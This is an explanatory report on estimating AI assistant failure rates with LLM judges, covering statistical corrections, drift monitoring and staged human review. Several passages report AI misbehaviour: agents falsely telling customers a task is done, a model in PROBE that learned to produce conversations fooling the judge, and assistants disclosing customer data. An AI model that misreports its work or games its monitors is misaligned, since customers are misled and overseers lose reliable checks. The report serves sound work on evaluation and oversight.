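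If the judge flags nothing, the correction can't recover the failures the judge missed. This happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined judges on agents that carry out transactions for customers. Where the judge did flag something, a sensitivity of about 20% suggested that the true rate was three to six times the flag rate. The paper treats this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured sensitivity on patterns of failure but calculated the flag rate over individual conversation turns. The customer-service company would have the same problem if it measured sensitivity per conversation and used it to correct a flag rate per message.

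For very rare events, correcting the rate within a smaller group can help. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for police reports of road crashes that mention pregnancy, which about one in a thousand do. According to the paper, the corrected count at that rate is meaningless unless specificity is near-perfect, so the correction was applied only to a preselected group of reports, in which the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher.

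The company could do something similar for data disclosures. Suppose a few lines of code pick out the 400 conversations a day in which the assistant's reply contains an address that isn't on the customer's account, and these include 18 of the 20 disclosures. A judge with 98% specificity would raise about 8 false alarms in this group, compared with 2,000 across all traffic. But the corrected figure would leave out the two disclosures outside the group, which the company could find only by auditing the remaining conversations.

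### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in *Science*. The company averages the judge's verdicts over many conversations, has people label a random subset, and adds the average difference on that subset (human label minus judge verdict) to the judge's overall average. PPI doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

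Suppose the judge reads 20,000 random conversations and flags 4.0% of them. Reviewers label 500 of these, chosen at random, with the following illustrative results:

| | Reviewers find a failure | Reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 5 | 16 |
| **Judge leaves it unflagged** | 1 | 478 |

The judge flags 21 of the 500 (4.2%) and the reviewers find 6 failures (1.2%), so the reviewers' rate is 3.0 points lower. The basic PPI estimate is 4.0% − 3.0% = 1.0%.

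Its margin of error comes from both samples:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 20,000)

The difference is −1 for each of the 16 false alarms, +1 for the one miss and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of about 0.033. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. The margin is therefore 1.6 points, compared with 0.95 points for the human labels alone. Adding the 20,000 verdicts makes the estimate less precise because the number of false alarms varies by chance from one labelled sample to another, and the correction varies with it.

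A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are noisy. The same estimate can be written as

failure rate = human rate in the subset + w × (flag rate in all judged conversations − flag rate in the subset)

With w = 1 the estimate is basic PPI, and with w = 0 it does not use the judge. In the example, the estimate is 1.2% + w × (4.0% − 4.2%). The judge flagged a slightly higher share of the subset than of the full 20,000, so the subset probably contains slightly too many failures, and w determines how much to adjust for that.

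The weight with the smallest margin of error is

w = covariance of human and judge verdicts / (variance of judge verdicts × (1 + n / N))

where n is the number of human labels and N is the number of judged conversations. Here it is 0.0095 / (0.0402 × 1.025), or about 0.23, and the estimate becomes 1.15% with a margin of 0.86 points. The table compares the methods on these illustrative data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin either way |
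|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, uncorrected | 4.0% | 0.27 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.2% | 0.95 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, using the 500 labels | 0.95% | 2.0 points |
| Basic PPI | 1.0% | 1.6 points |
| Weighted PPI | 1.15% | 0.86 points |

The uncorrected flag rate has by far the smallest margin of error but is far from every other estimate, so a manager who compared only the margins would choose the worst estimate.

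### How many human labels a judge is worth

The gain from weighted PPI depends on the correlation ρ between the human and judge verdicts. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

In the example, ρ² is about 0.19, so the 500 human labels combined with the judge's 20,000 verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 613 human labels would alone. The verdicts save the company 113 human labels, or less than six hours of reviewing at three minutes each. At the prices in the previous section, the verdicts would cost $12 from the cheapest judge and $1,200 from the most expensive, so the cheapest judge would be worth using for this purpose and the most expensive probably would not.

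Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made each human label worth about one and a half labels in simulations, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the example falls just below 0.2, so it adds little to an estimate of how many failures there are, though it could still be useful for finding failures to repair.

Improving specificity again helps most. With a failure rate of 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a ρ² of about 0.20. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would increase ρ² only to 0.24, while raising its specificity to 99.5% would increase it to 0.58. With that higher specificity, the 500 labels would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,100 labels without the judge.

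### Intervals with only six failures

All of these margins assume a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with only six failures. For yes-or-no data, Arawjo recommends the Wilson score interval, which is wider on the upper side when the rate is close to zero. For the human labels alone, the Wilson interval runs from 0.55% to 2.6%, while the bell-curve interval runs from 0.25% to 2.15%. The bell-curve interval understates the upper end, which matters more for a risk assessment.

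Arawjo's software, evalstats, also applies PPI to the Wilson interval. One can roughly approximate this by hand by treating the weighted estimate as if it came from 613 human labels, which gives an interval of about 0.6% to 2.4%.

Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate using Lang and Reiczigel's method. The method first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count of flags. On the example data, the interval runs from zero to 3.2%.

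None of this helps much with the 20 severe failures a day. A random subset of 500 conversations will probably contain none of them. Weighted PPI then gives an estimate of zero with a margin of zero, although by the rule of three the rate could be as high as 0.6%. Arawjo warns of a similar problem when a judge agrees with people on every labelled case, because PPI then treats the judge as perfect. As a precaution, one can add two imaginary cases to the labels, one false alarm and one miss.

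### Tests on simulated and real data

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on a simulated judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. In each run, the judge scored 1,000 answers, and they estimated its error rates from 200 other labelled answers. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy from 0 to 100%. At all but a few levels, the 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

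Lee and colleagues then estimated how often each of six models won on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers used 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest to test the estimates, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

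They also asked when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity does so only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. At the company's 1% failure rate, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity above about 99.3% to meet it.

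The precision of the Rogan-Gladen estimate also depends on how the company divides its labels between failures and acceptable conversations, and an equal split is inefficient when failures are rare. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set, then collecting more of whichever kind of case adds most to the uncertainty. For a judge with a 4% flag rate, 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, their rule would assign about 35 of 500 labels to failures and the rest to acceptable conversations. The margin of error would be about 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for an equal split.

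Arawjo instead tested whether PPI helps determine if two or more systems really differ. The simulations covered nine standard statistical tests in 2,046 situations each, with 200 repetitions, or about 3.7 million trials. They varied the judge's bias and noise, the number of cases and the number of human labels. The systems being compared were always equally good, so a sound test should report a difference only about 5% of the time. The PPI versions stayed close to this rate, but tests on raw judge scores often went far above it. In one setting with yes-or-no verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time.

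The false finding described earlier came from 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but scores averaged across six judges did (p = 0.0002), partly because the judges scored essays about being busy too high and those about distance learning slightly too low. With 30 human labels per topic, the PPI test showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the labelling with 300 random selections of essays, the test showed a significant difference in 15 of them (5%).

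A company that compares failure rates for clothing and electronics could make the same mistake if its judge were stricter about one of them. Judge bias can also hide a real difference. In a demonstration on synthetic data, a judge rated long answers too highly, which hid a real improvement in a version that wrote shorter ones. Correcting for the bias with 15 human labels per version revealed the improvement.

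### What the corrections assume

PPI requires the human labels to come from a random subset of the judged conversations. Suppose the company instead used a validation set in which half the cases were failures. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 46.5% of that set, and people would label 50% as failures, so PPI would add 3.5 points to the 4% flag rate. The estimate would be 7.5% when the true rate was 1.15%.

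Rogan-Gladen works with an enriched validation set because it uses the set only to estimate the judge's error rates on each kind of case. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% but the rate in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained accurate, but PPI did not. A company with a random labelled subset should therefore usually choose weighted PPI, while one with only an enriched validation set needs Rogan-Gladen.

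Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the validation set and in live traffic. They may differ if the known failures in the validation set came from complaints. Lee and colleagues mention answer length, style and type of prompt as other possible causes, and suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. PPI avoids this assumption as long as the labels and the verdicts come from the same traffic. If the company applies last month's correction to this month's flags, both methods assume that the error rates haven't changed.

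Both methods also assume the human labels are correct. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of acceptable conversations as failures, the corrected estimate would settle near 2% instead of the true 1%, however many conversations the judge read.

### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

OpenAI had to measure very rare events when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. It was counting signs of distress in users' messages, not failures of the assistant, but false alarms and misses affect the count in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these initial estimates:

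| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

OpenAI says that such conversations are hard to detect, that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures, and that the estimates may change substantially. Some users appear in more than one category, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI also says that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy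 people than sick ones.

An estimated one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical detector with a specificity of 99.99% would flag the same share even if none of the messages came from someone in an emergency. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, and false alarms were independent, someone who sent 50 ordinary messages in a week would have a 0.5% chance of being counted, about seven times the reported 0.07% of users. Missed cases would lower the estimates, so the true figures could be lower or higher than those reported.

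Outsiders can't tell how much either problem affects OpenAI's figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes such an estimate report whether and how they corrected it, how many labelled cases they used, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals. OpenAI's announcement included none of this for its prevalence estimates. It did report that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, but they were assessing whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether the user was in an emergency.

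In the announcement's tests, the updated GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour in more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations 92% of the time, but the remaining 8% is not its failure rate for such conversations in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new tests concentrate on cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

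Two later OpenAI updates contain no new prevalence estimate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a larger user base of more than 900 million people a week and describes new tests that simulate long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had warned in October that its later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

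People still cite the October figures. An article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), argues that even if the figures are imprecise, they imply that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress talk to a chatbot. That may well be true of a service with 800 million users, but the figures alone don't establish it, because at rates this low false alarms could account for most of the count.

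## Telling a change in the system from a change in the judge

Suppose the flag rate on the company's dashboard rose from 4% in September to 5% in October. The assistant may be getting worse, but several other changes could also cause the rise.

| What changed | Invented example | Effect on the flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users or topics | A winter sale brings more questions about coats | Rises if the assistant or the judge makes more mistakes about coats |
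| The assistant's model or prompt | The company switches to a cheaper model | Follows the failure rate, unless the judge is better or worse at spotting the new model's mistakes |
| Tools or documents | Someone deletes the help page on coat returns | Rises, although the assistant's model and prompt are the same |
| The judge's model | The provider replaces the model behind the judge | May rise or fall, although the assistant's replies are as good as before |
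| The criterion | An engineer tells the judge to flag vague answers too | Rises, because more replies now count as failures |

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can start to disagree with people more often even if nobody changes it, because the users, the policies or the mix of cases have changed. For example, a judge that works well on clothing might raise many false alarms once the company starts selling furniture. Rewording the judge's instruction can correct known mistakes but cause new ones on cases it used to handle well. The company should therefore treat every edit to the instruction as a new version of the judge and record its date.

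### Control charts

The company first needs to know whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a figure over time with a line at its usual level and a limit on either side. The limits are usually three standard errors from the line:

limits = b ± 3 × √(b × (1 − b) / n)

Here b is the baseline flag rate and n is the number of conversations judged each day. With a baseline of 4% and 1,000 conversations a day, the limits are about 2.1% and 5.9%. If nothing has changed, the daily flag rate will fall outside them by chance about once a year.

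Such wide limits make the chart slow to show small changes. If the underlying flag rate rose to 5%, each day's rate would have about an 11% chance of exceeding 5.9%, so the company would wait nine days on average for a signal. A weekly chart of 7,000 conversations has limits of 3.3% and 4.7%, and would have about an 87% chance of showing the rise in its first full week.

The formula covers only sampling error. If the judge read all 100,000 conversations a day, the limits would be 3.8% and 4.2%, and ordinary variation between a Monday and a Saturday could push the rate outside them. With that much data, the company should base its limits on how much the rate varied during earlier, uneventful weeks.

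### The cost of repeated checks

Narrower limits would reveal changes sooner but cause more false alarms. Suppose the company compares each day's flag rate with the baseline, using a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Even with three-standard-error limits, the chance is about 63% over a year of daily tests.

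*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only when the sample size is fixed in advance. Someone who watches a dashboard and acts when a result looks alarming has not fixed the sample size. In *Who Drifted*, repeating a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

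### A test that allows continuous checking

One method that avoids this problem is the e-process. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the flag rate is above 4%. The odds are fair, so if the rate is 4%, she neither gains nor loses on average. If she becomes rich, the rate has probably risen.

Each conversation multiplies her money by

e = 1 + λ × (x − 0.04)

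where x is 1 if the judge flags the conversation and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, has to be set before the verdict is known. With λ = 0.26, a flag multiplies her money by about 1.25 and an unflagged conversation multiplies it by about 0.99.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this kind of running product to monitor models. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, by a theorem Ville published in 1939. If the alarm is set at $20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if staff check after every conversation for years.

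If the flag rate rises to 5% on the first day, a day with 50 flags in 1,000 conversations more than triples her money, and she passes $20 on the third day. But she loses two-thirds of her money on a day at exactly 4%. If the rise came after a quiet month, she would have almost nothing left to bet, and the alarm would come very late. Practical versions therefore adjust λ based on earlier results, keeping the bets small until there is some sign of a change. The company could also restart the process every month, but each restart would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

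### When the judge changes and the assistant doesn't

Neither a control chart nor an e-process on the flag rate shows why the rate has risen. Suppose the provider updates the judge's model, and the judge now wrongly flags 4% of acceptable conversations instead of 3%. It still catches 90% of failures. These are the illustrative results for a day with 1,000 failures:

| | Before the update | After the update |
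|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 3,960 |
| Flag rate | 3.87% | 4.86% |

The flag rate rises by about a percentage point, although the assistant makes as many mistakes as before. If the company kept correcting the flag rate with the judge's old error rates, its estimate of the failure rate would rise from 1% to 2.1%. The company might then undo a harmless change to the assistant. A judge that became more lenient could similarly hide a real decline in the assistant's performance.

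*Who Drifted* describes a way to tell these cases apart automatically. The operator keeps a fixed set of human-scored items, called anchors. While scoring live traffic, the judge also re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. One e-process tracks the scores on live traffic, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors. The anchors never change, so a change in the assistant can't affect that gap.

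If only the live-traffic alarm goes off, the software attributes the change to the system. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the live-traffic alarm, the software attributes the change to the judge. It allows for this delay because a change in the judge can trigger the live-traffic alarm before the anchor alarm.

The experiments used simulated streams of 1,200 AI-written responses, with the change after item 300. For every five items, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave average scores up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The software identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the switch. On a dataset of summaries, it identified the change in 50 of 60 runs.

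That experiment could not show whether the software would misclassify a change in the judge as a decline in the system, because the live-traffic alarm responded only to falling scores. A harder test changed the judge by giving the same model a stricter instruction. With an allowed delay of 300 items, the software correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the responses and in all 120 on the summaries. This accuracy depended on re-scoring anchors frequently. With only 50 anchors, one anchor re-scored for every 20 items, and an allowed delay of 50 items, the software wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

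If the judge and the system change together, the software reports only the change in the judge, so staff still have to check the system afterwards. The software may also miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, because it pools the anchors from all topics. Small changes in specificity would be hard for the customer-service company to detect. By the formula above, with the best choice of λ, the company would need roughly 1,900 verdicts on acceptable anchors to detect a rise in false flags from 3% to 4%.

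### Finding the cause step by step

If the company knows when the judge changed, it can compare the old and new versions directly. It needs stored traces from before and after the rise, the refund policy that applied to each trace, access to both versions of the judge, and a fixed set of human-labeled traces.

1. Draw several thousand random traces from before the rise and as many from after it.
2. Run the old judge and the new judge on both samples, using the same instruction unless the instruction is what changed. Run the old judge twice, to see how many of its verdicts change without any update.
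3. Compare the four flag rates.
4. Run both judges on the fixed labelled set to see which is more accurate.
5. Have people label some of the new traces, including ones that neither judge flagged.

The illustrative table below shows what different results would suggest.

| Old judge, old traffic | New judge, old traffic | Old judge, new traffic | New judge, new traffic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
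| 3.9% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% | The judge changed |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | The assistant or its traffic changed |
| 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | Both changed |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% | The judges differ on something new in the traffic |

Comparing two judges on the same traces is fairly precise. If the new judge adds 12 flags and drops 2 in a sample of 1,000, its flag rate is 1 percentage point higher, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Comparing old and new traffic is less precise, so the company would need about 10,000 conversations from each period for a similar margin.

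If the old judge also flags more of the new traffic, the company still has to find out whether the increase comes from a change in the assistant or in what customers ask. It can compare flag rates within each topic, or run stored customer questions through the old and new versions of the assistant.

More flags from a new judge may also mean that it catches failures the old one missed. Reviewers can check by reading only the traces where the judges disagree. If the judges disagree on 140 of 10,000 traces, reading those takes about seven hours at three minutes each.

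The human labels also go out of date. If the company extends its return period for coats, labels based on the old policy will be wrong for new conversations, and a set collected before the company sold furniture can't show how the judge handles furniture. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix refreshed its labels while testing short, AI-written explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, judges checked hundreds of thousands of explanations and people rated about 300, which Netflix added to the labelled set. When agreement between a judge and the raters fell too far, software revised the judge's instruction, subject to human review.

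Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt as a sign that the writing model has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. A stricter judge would lower that share too, so the fall could be misleading by itself. The weekly human ratings are better evidence of whether the model or the judge changed.

### When the provider retires the old judge

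If the old judge runs on a provider's servers, the company loses access when the provider retires the model. If the company kept the old traces and verdicts, it lacks only the old judge's verdicts on new traffic. It can still run the new judge on the old traces to measure how the two judges differ, and compare the new judge's flag rate between the two periods.

But it can no longer check whether the judges differ more on new topics than on old ones. It also can't extend the old series of flag rates, rerun a disputed verdict or test the old judge on newly labelled failures. If it has also deleted the old traces, perhaps for privacy, it has only two flag rates from different judges on different traffic, and can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change of judge and how much from the change in traffic.

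The company can reduce the loss by running both judges on the same traffic for a few weeks before the old one disappears. It could also use an open-weight model, whose files it can keep. Choosing a dated version from a provider is weaker protection because a fixed version name does not guarantee that the underlying model stays the same, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) points out.

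### How much judges change between versions and runs

Zhang and Yang asked successive versions of three open-weight models to score the same machine-learning research proposals. They then counted how many proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed between versions.

| Replacement | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
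| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this change would have happened without a new version, because a judge can score the same proposal differently from one run to the next. Replacing the version produced 12 percentage points more change than rerunning the same one for Qwen, 35 more for Gemma and 14 more for Mistral. For Qwen and Mistral, most of the change was apparently ordinary variation between runs. Without the reruns, a reader could have mistakenly attributed all of it to the update.

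Averages also hid some changes. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. A customer-service judge could similarly keep its flag rate at 4% while flagging different conversations, and a control chart of the flag rate would not show the change. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each. It did not have this problem when it reviewed code, so a test on one task may be a poor guide to a judge's behavior on another.

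Judges from commercial providers changed too. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two models put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on labelled examples before replacing the old one. If the new judge gives a single score to most of the examples, the operator should not use it. If it ranks them differently than the old judge does, the operator should rescore old material or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, adjusting the scores may be enough. Zhang and Yang set the numerical thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data. The thresholds gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of models, but nobody has yet tested the procedure on a replacement in live use.

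A newer judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges. On three datasets where the judge chose between two answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

When Yang and colleagues ran a small Qwen model as a judge five times on each case and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it mostly repeated its mistakes. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) proposed measuring a judge's consistency over repeated runs with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. This can identify unstable judges, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would score well.

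Yang and colleagues also show why operators should store the judge's raw replies. In an experiment where judges debated each other, the software counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. The verdicts changed a lot during the debates, but without the raw replies nobody could tell how much this rule contributed. An update that altered the format of a judge's replies could distort a flag rate in the same way.

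### The MedJUDGE thresholds

Li and colleagues propose monitoring thresholds for healthcare in their MedJUDGE framework. A hospital would regularly run its judge on fixed cases with known answers, called sentinel cases, and raise an alert if performance deviated from the baseline by more than 5%. It would hold a formal review if people overrode more than 15% of the judge's verdicts. They also recommend fixing the version of the judge, repeating the full validation before any update, and recalibrating periodically, for example every quarter. High-risk uses would need continuous monitoring with control charts or similar methods.

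Li and colleagues have not tested these thresholds, and they describe MedJUDGE as a conceptual framework whose requirements are hypotheses.

The 5% threshold would be too coarse for the customer-service company. In the earlier illustration, the judge's specificity fell from 97% to 96%, which raised the flag rate by about a quarter. If the sentinel cases were half failures and half acceptable conversations, the judge's accuracy on them would fall only from 93.5% to 93%, which would not trigger an alert.

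The effect of the 15% threshold depends on which verdicts people review. If the company's reviewers read only flagged conversations, they would override about 77% of the verdicts even before the judge changed, so the company would always be under formal review. If they read a random sample of all conversations, they would override about 3% before the update and 4% after it, and neither rate would trigger the review.

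## Screening in stages, alerts and human review

A person has to review each conversation the judge flags, and when a failure is rare, most flags are false alarms. Suppose a company wants an alert whenever its assistant discloses another customer's data, which happens in about 20 of its 100,000 conversations a day. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% that checks every conversation would catch 18 disclosures and wrongly flag about 1,000 acceptable conversations, so its precision would be 18 / 1,018, or 1.8%. If each flag took three minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 51 hours on each day's flags.

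A second judge could reread only the flagged conversations. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real disclosures and 5% of the false alarms:

| | Disclosures flagged | False alarms | Precision | Daily reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first judge | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 51 hours |
| After the second judge | 16 | 50 | 24% | 3.3 hours |

Overall sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The second judge can only remove flags, so it can't recover the two disclosures the first missed, and it wrongly clears about two more.

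The company has to measure that 5% on the first judge's false alarms, not on ordinary conversations. Those 1,000 conversations look the most like disclosures, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the second judge kept 40% of the false alarms, precision would be only about 4%.

A judge's specificity can also be far below 99%. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge checked 207 cases for policy breaches by agents with tools. It flagged 77% of them, while human reviewers found breaches in 20%. The judge missed only 4 breaches but wrongly flagged 121 cases, nearly three-quarters of the acceptable ones.

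### Cheap checks first, people last

Checks usually run from cheapest to most expensive, because each stage reads only what the previous one passed on. At the list prices given earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read all 100,000 conversations for $60, and GPT-6 Astra could reread the 1,018 flagged ones for about $61. Using GPT-6 Astra for everything would cost $6,000.

The first stage can be a simple classifier instead of a language model that writes out a verdict. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false successes, where an agent tells a customer a task is done when it isn't, such as by confirming a return that doesn't exist. On simulated customer-service tasks, no judge setup scored above 0.65 at detecting them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers ran 3,300 times faster than the judges and found four to eight times as many false successes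 for the same amount of human review. But a classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may do badly on failures unlike those examples.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two-stage screening, and a case it missed, in Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A fast classifier, tuned to miss as little as possible, screens users' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and removes false alarms. One user had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. The screening system did not flag later messages that contained only the code, although the chatbot itself recognised it and offered crisis resources.

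Each stage has a threshold, and setting it to flag more cases reduces missed failures but gives the next stage more work. The illustration below varies the first judge's threshold and leaves the second judge unchanged.

| First judge's threshold | Sensitivity / specificity | Disclosures reaching reviewers | False alarms reaching reviewers | Daily reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% / 97% | 17 | 150 | 8.4 hours |
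| Middle | 90% / 99% | 16 | 50 | 3.3 hours |
| High | 70% / 99.8% | 13 | 10 | 1.1 hours |

Using the low threshold instead of the middle one catches about one more disclosure a day but requires five more hours of reading. The extra reading may be worthwhile for a leaked medical record but not for a leaked order number.

Early stages should generally have low thresholds for flagging, because the cases they discard get no further review. A judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) would suit this role. It caught seven of the eight medical answers that physicians considered unsafe, and flagged roughly four safe answers for every unsafe one it caught. Eight cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely.

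Code can check a judge's flags at a later stage if the failure leaves a record. *PROBE* trained a model to provoke policy breaches in other agents. During training, the number of times the judge flagged an agent for making a change without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a code check confirmed none of these flags. The model had apparently learned to produce conversations that fool the judge. Code checks can't replace the judge entirely because they miss breaches that take interpretation to recognise.

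### Judges that abstain

A judge can also abstain from uncertain cases. In selective judging, software accepts a verdict only if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the software sends the case to a stronger judge or a person.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the threshold in a way that limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. The operator sets a limit α and an allowed risk δ, and the guarantee is

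P(error rate among accepted verdicts ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that at most one accepted verdict in ten is wrong. The calibration works as follows:

1. Collect labelled cases from the traffic that the judge will assess, and record the judge's verdict and uncertainty on each.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the verdicts it would accept and how many of them are wrong.
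3. Calculate an exact upper limit on the true error rate from those two counts.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts while its upper limit stays below α.

For example, suppose one threshold would accept 200 verdicts, of which 12 (6%) are wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is about 9.5%, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold would accept 300 verdicts with 24 errors (8%), but its upper limit is about 11%, so it fails.

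Badshah and colleagues measure uncertainty from the probabilities p and 1 − p that the model assigns to the two possible verdicts:

U = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

This is zero when the model is certain and highest when p is 0.5. The operator needs access to the model's internal probabilities to calculate it.

If the judge's verdict is too uncertain, the software searches the web and runs the judge again with the top three results. The judge abstains only if the new verdict is also too uncertain, as measured against a second threshold. A customer-service judge might similarly look up the order record before passing a case to a person.

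Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to factual questions, using 2,000 questions from each of four sets. They split each set in half at random 100 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of question set, answering model and judge. The labels treated as correct came from another small model that compared each answer with a reference, so errors in those labels would affect the results.

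At low limits, most verdicts were not accepted. The table gives the share accepted when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on an easier set (TriviaQA) and a harder one (HotpotQA).

| Limit on errors | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, corrected | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 30% |

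The corrected columns matter because the guarantee strictly holds only for thresholds fixed in advance. The main procedure tries up to a million pairs of thresholds and keeps the best, so a bad pair is more likely to look good by chance. The correction accounts for every pair tried, but with it the procedure accepts almost no cases at a 10% limit. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is much too cautious, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Their test results support this, but an operator who uses the uncorrected thresholds has good evidence, not proof, that the error rate is low.

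Most of the improvement came from the extra evidence. With a 20% limit on HotpotQA, the judge could accept 5% of verdicts from memory alone, 7% when it was also asked whether its first verdict was correct, and 74% when it had search results. A second stage that rereads the same evidence may therefore add much less than one that looks up new information.

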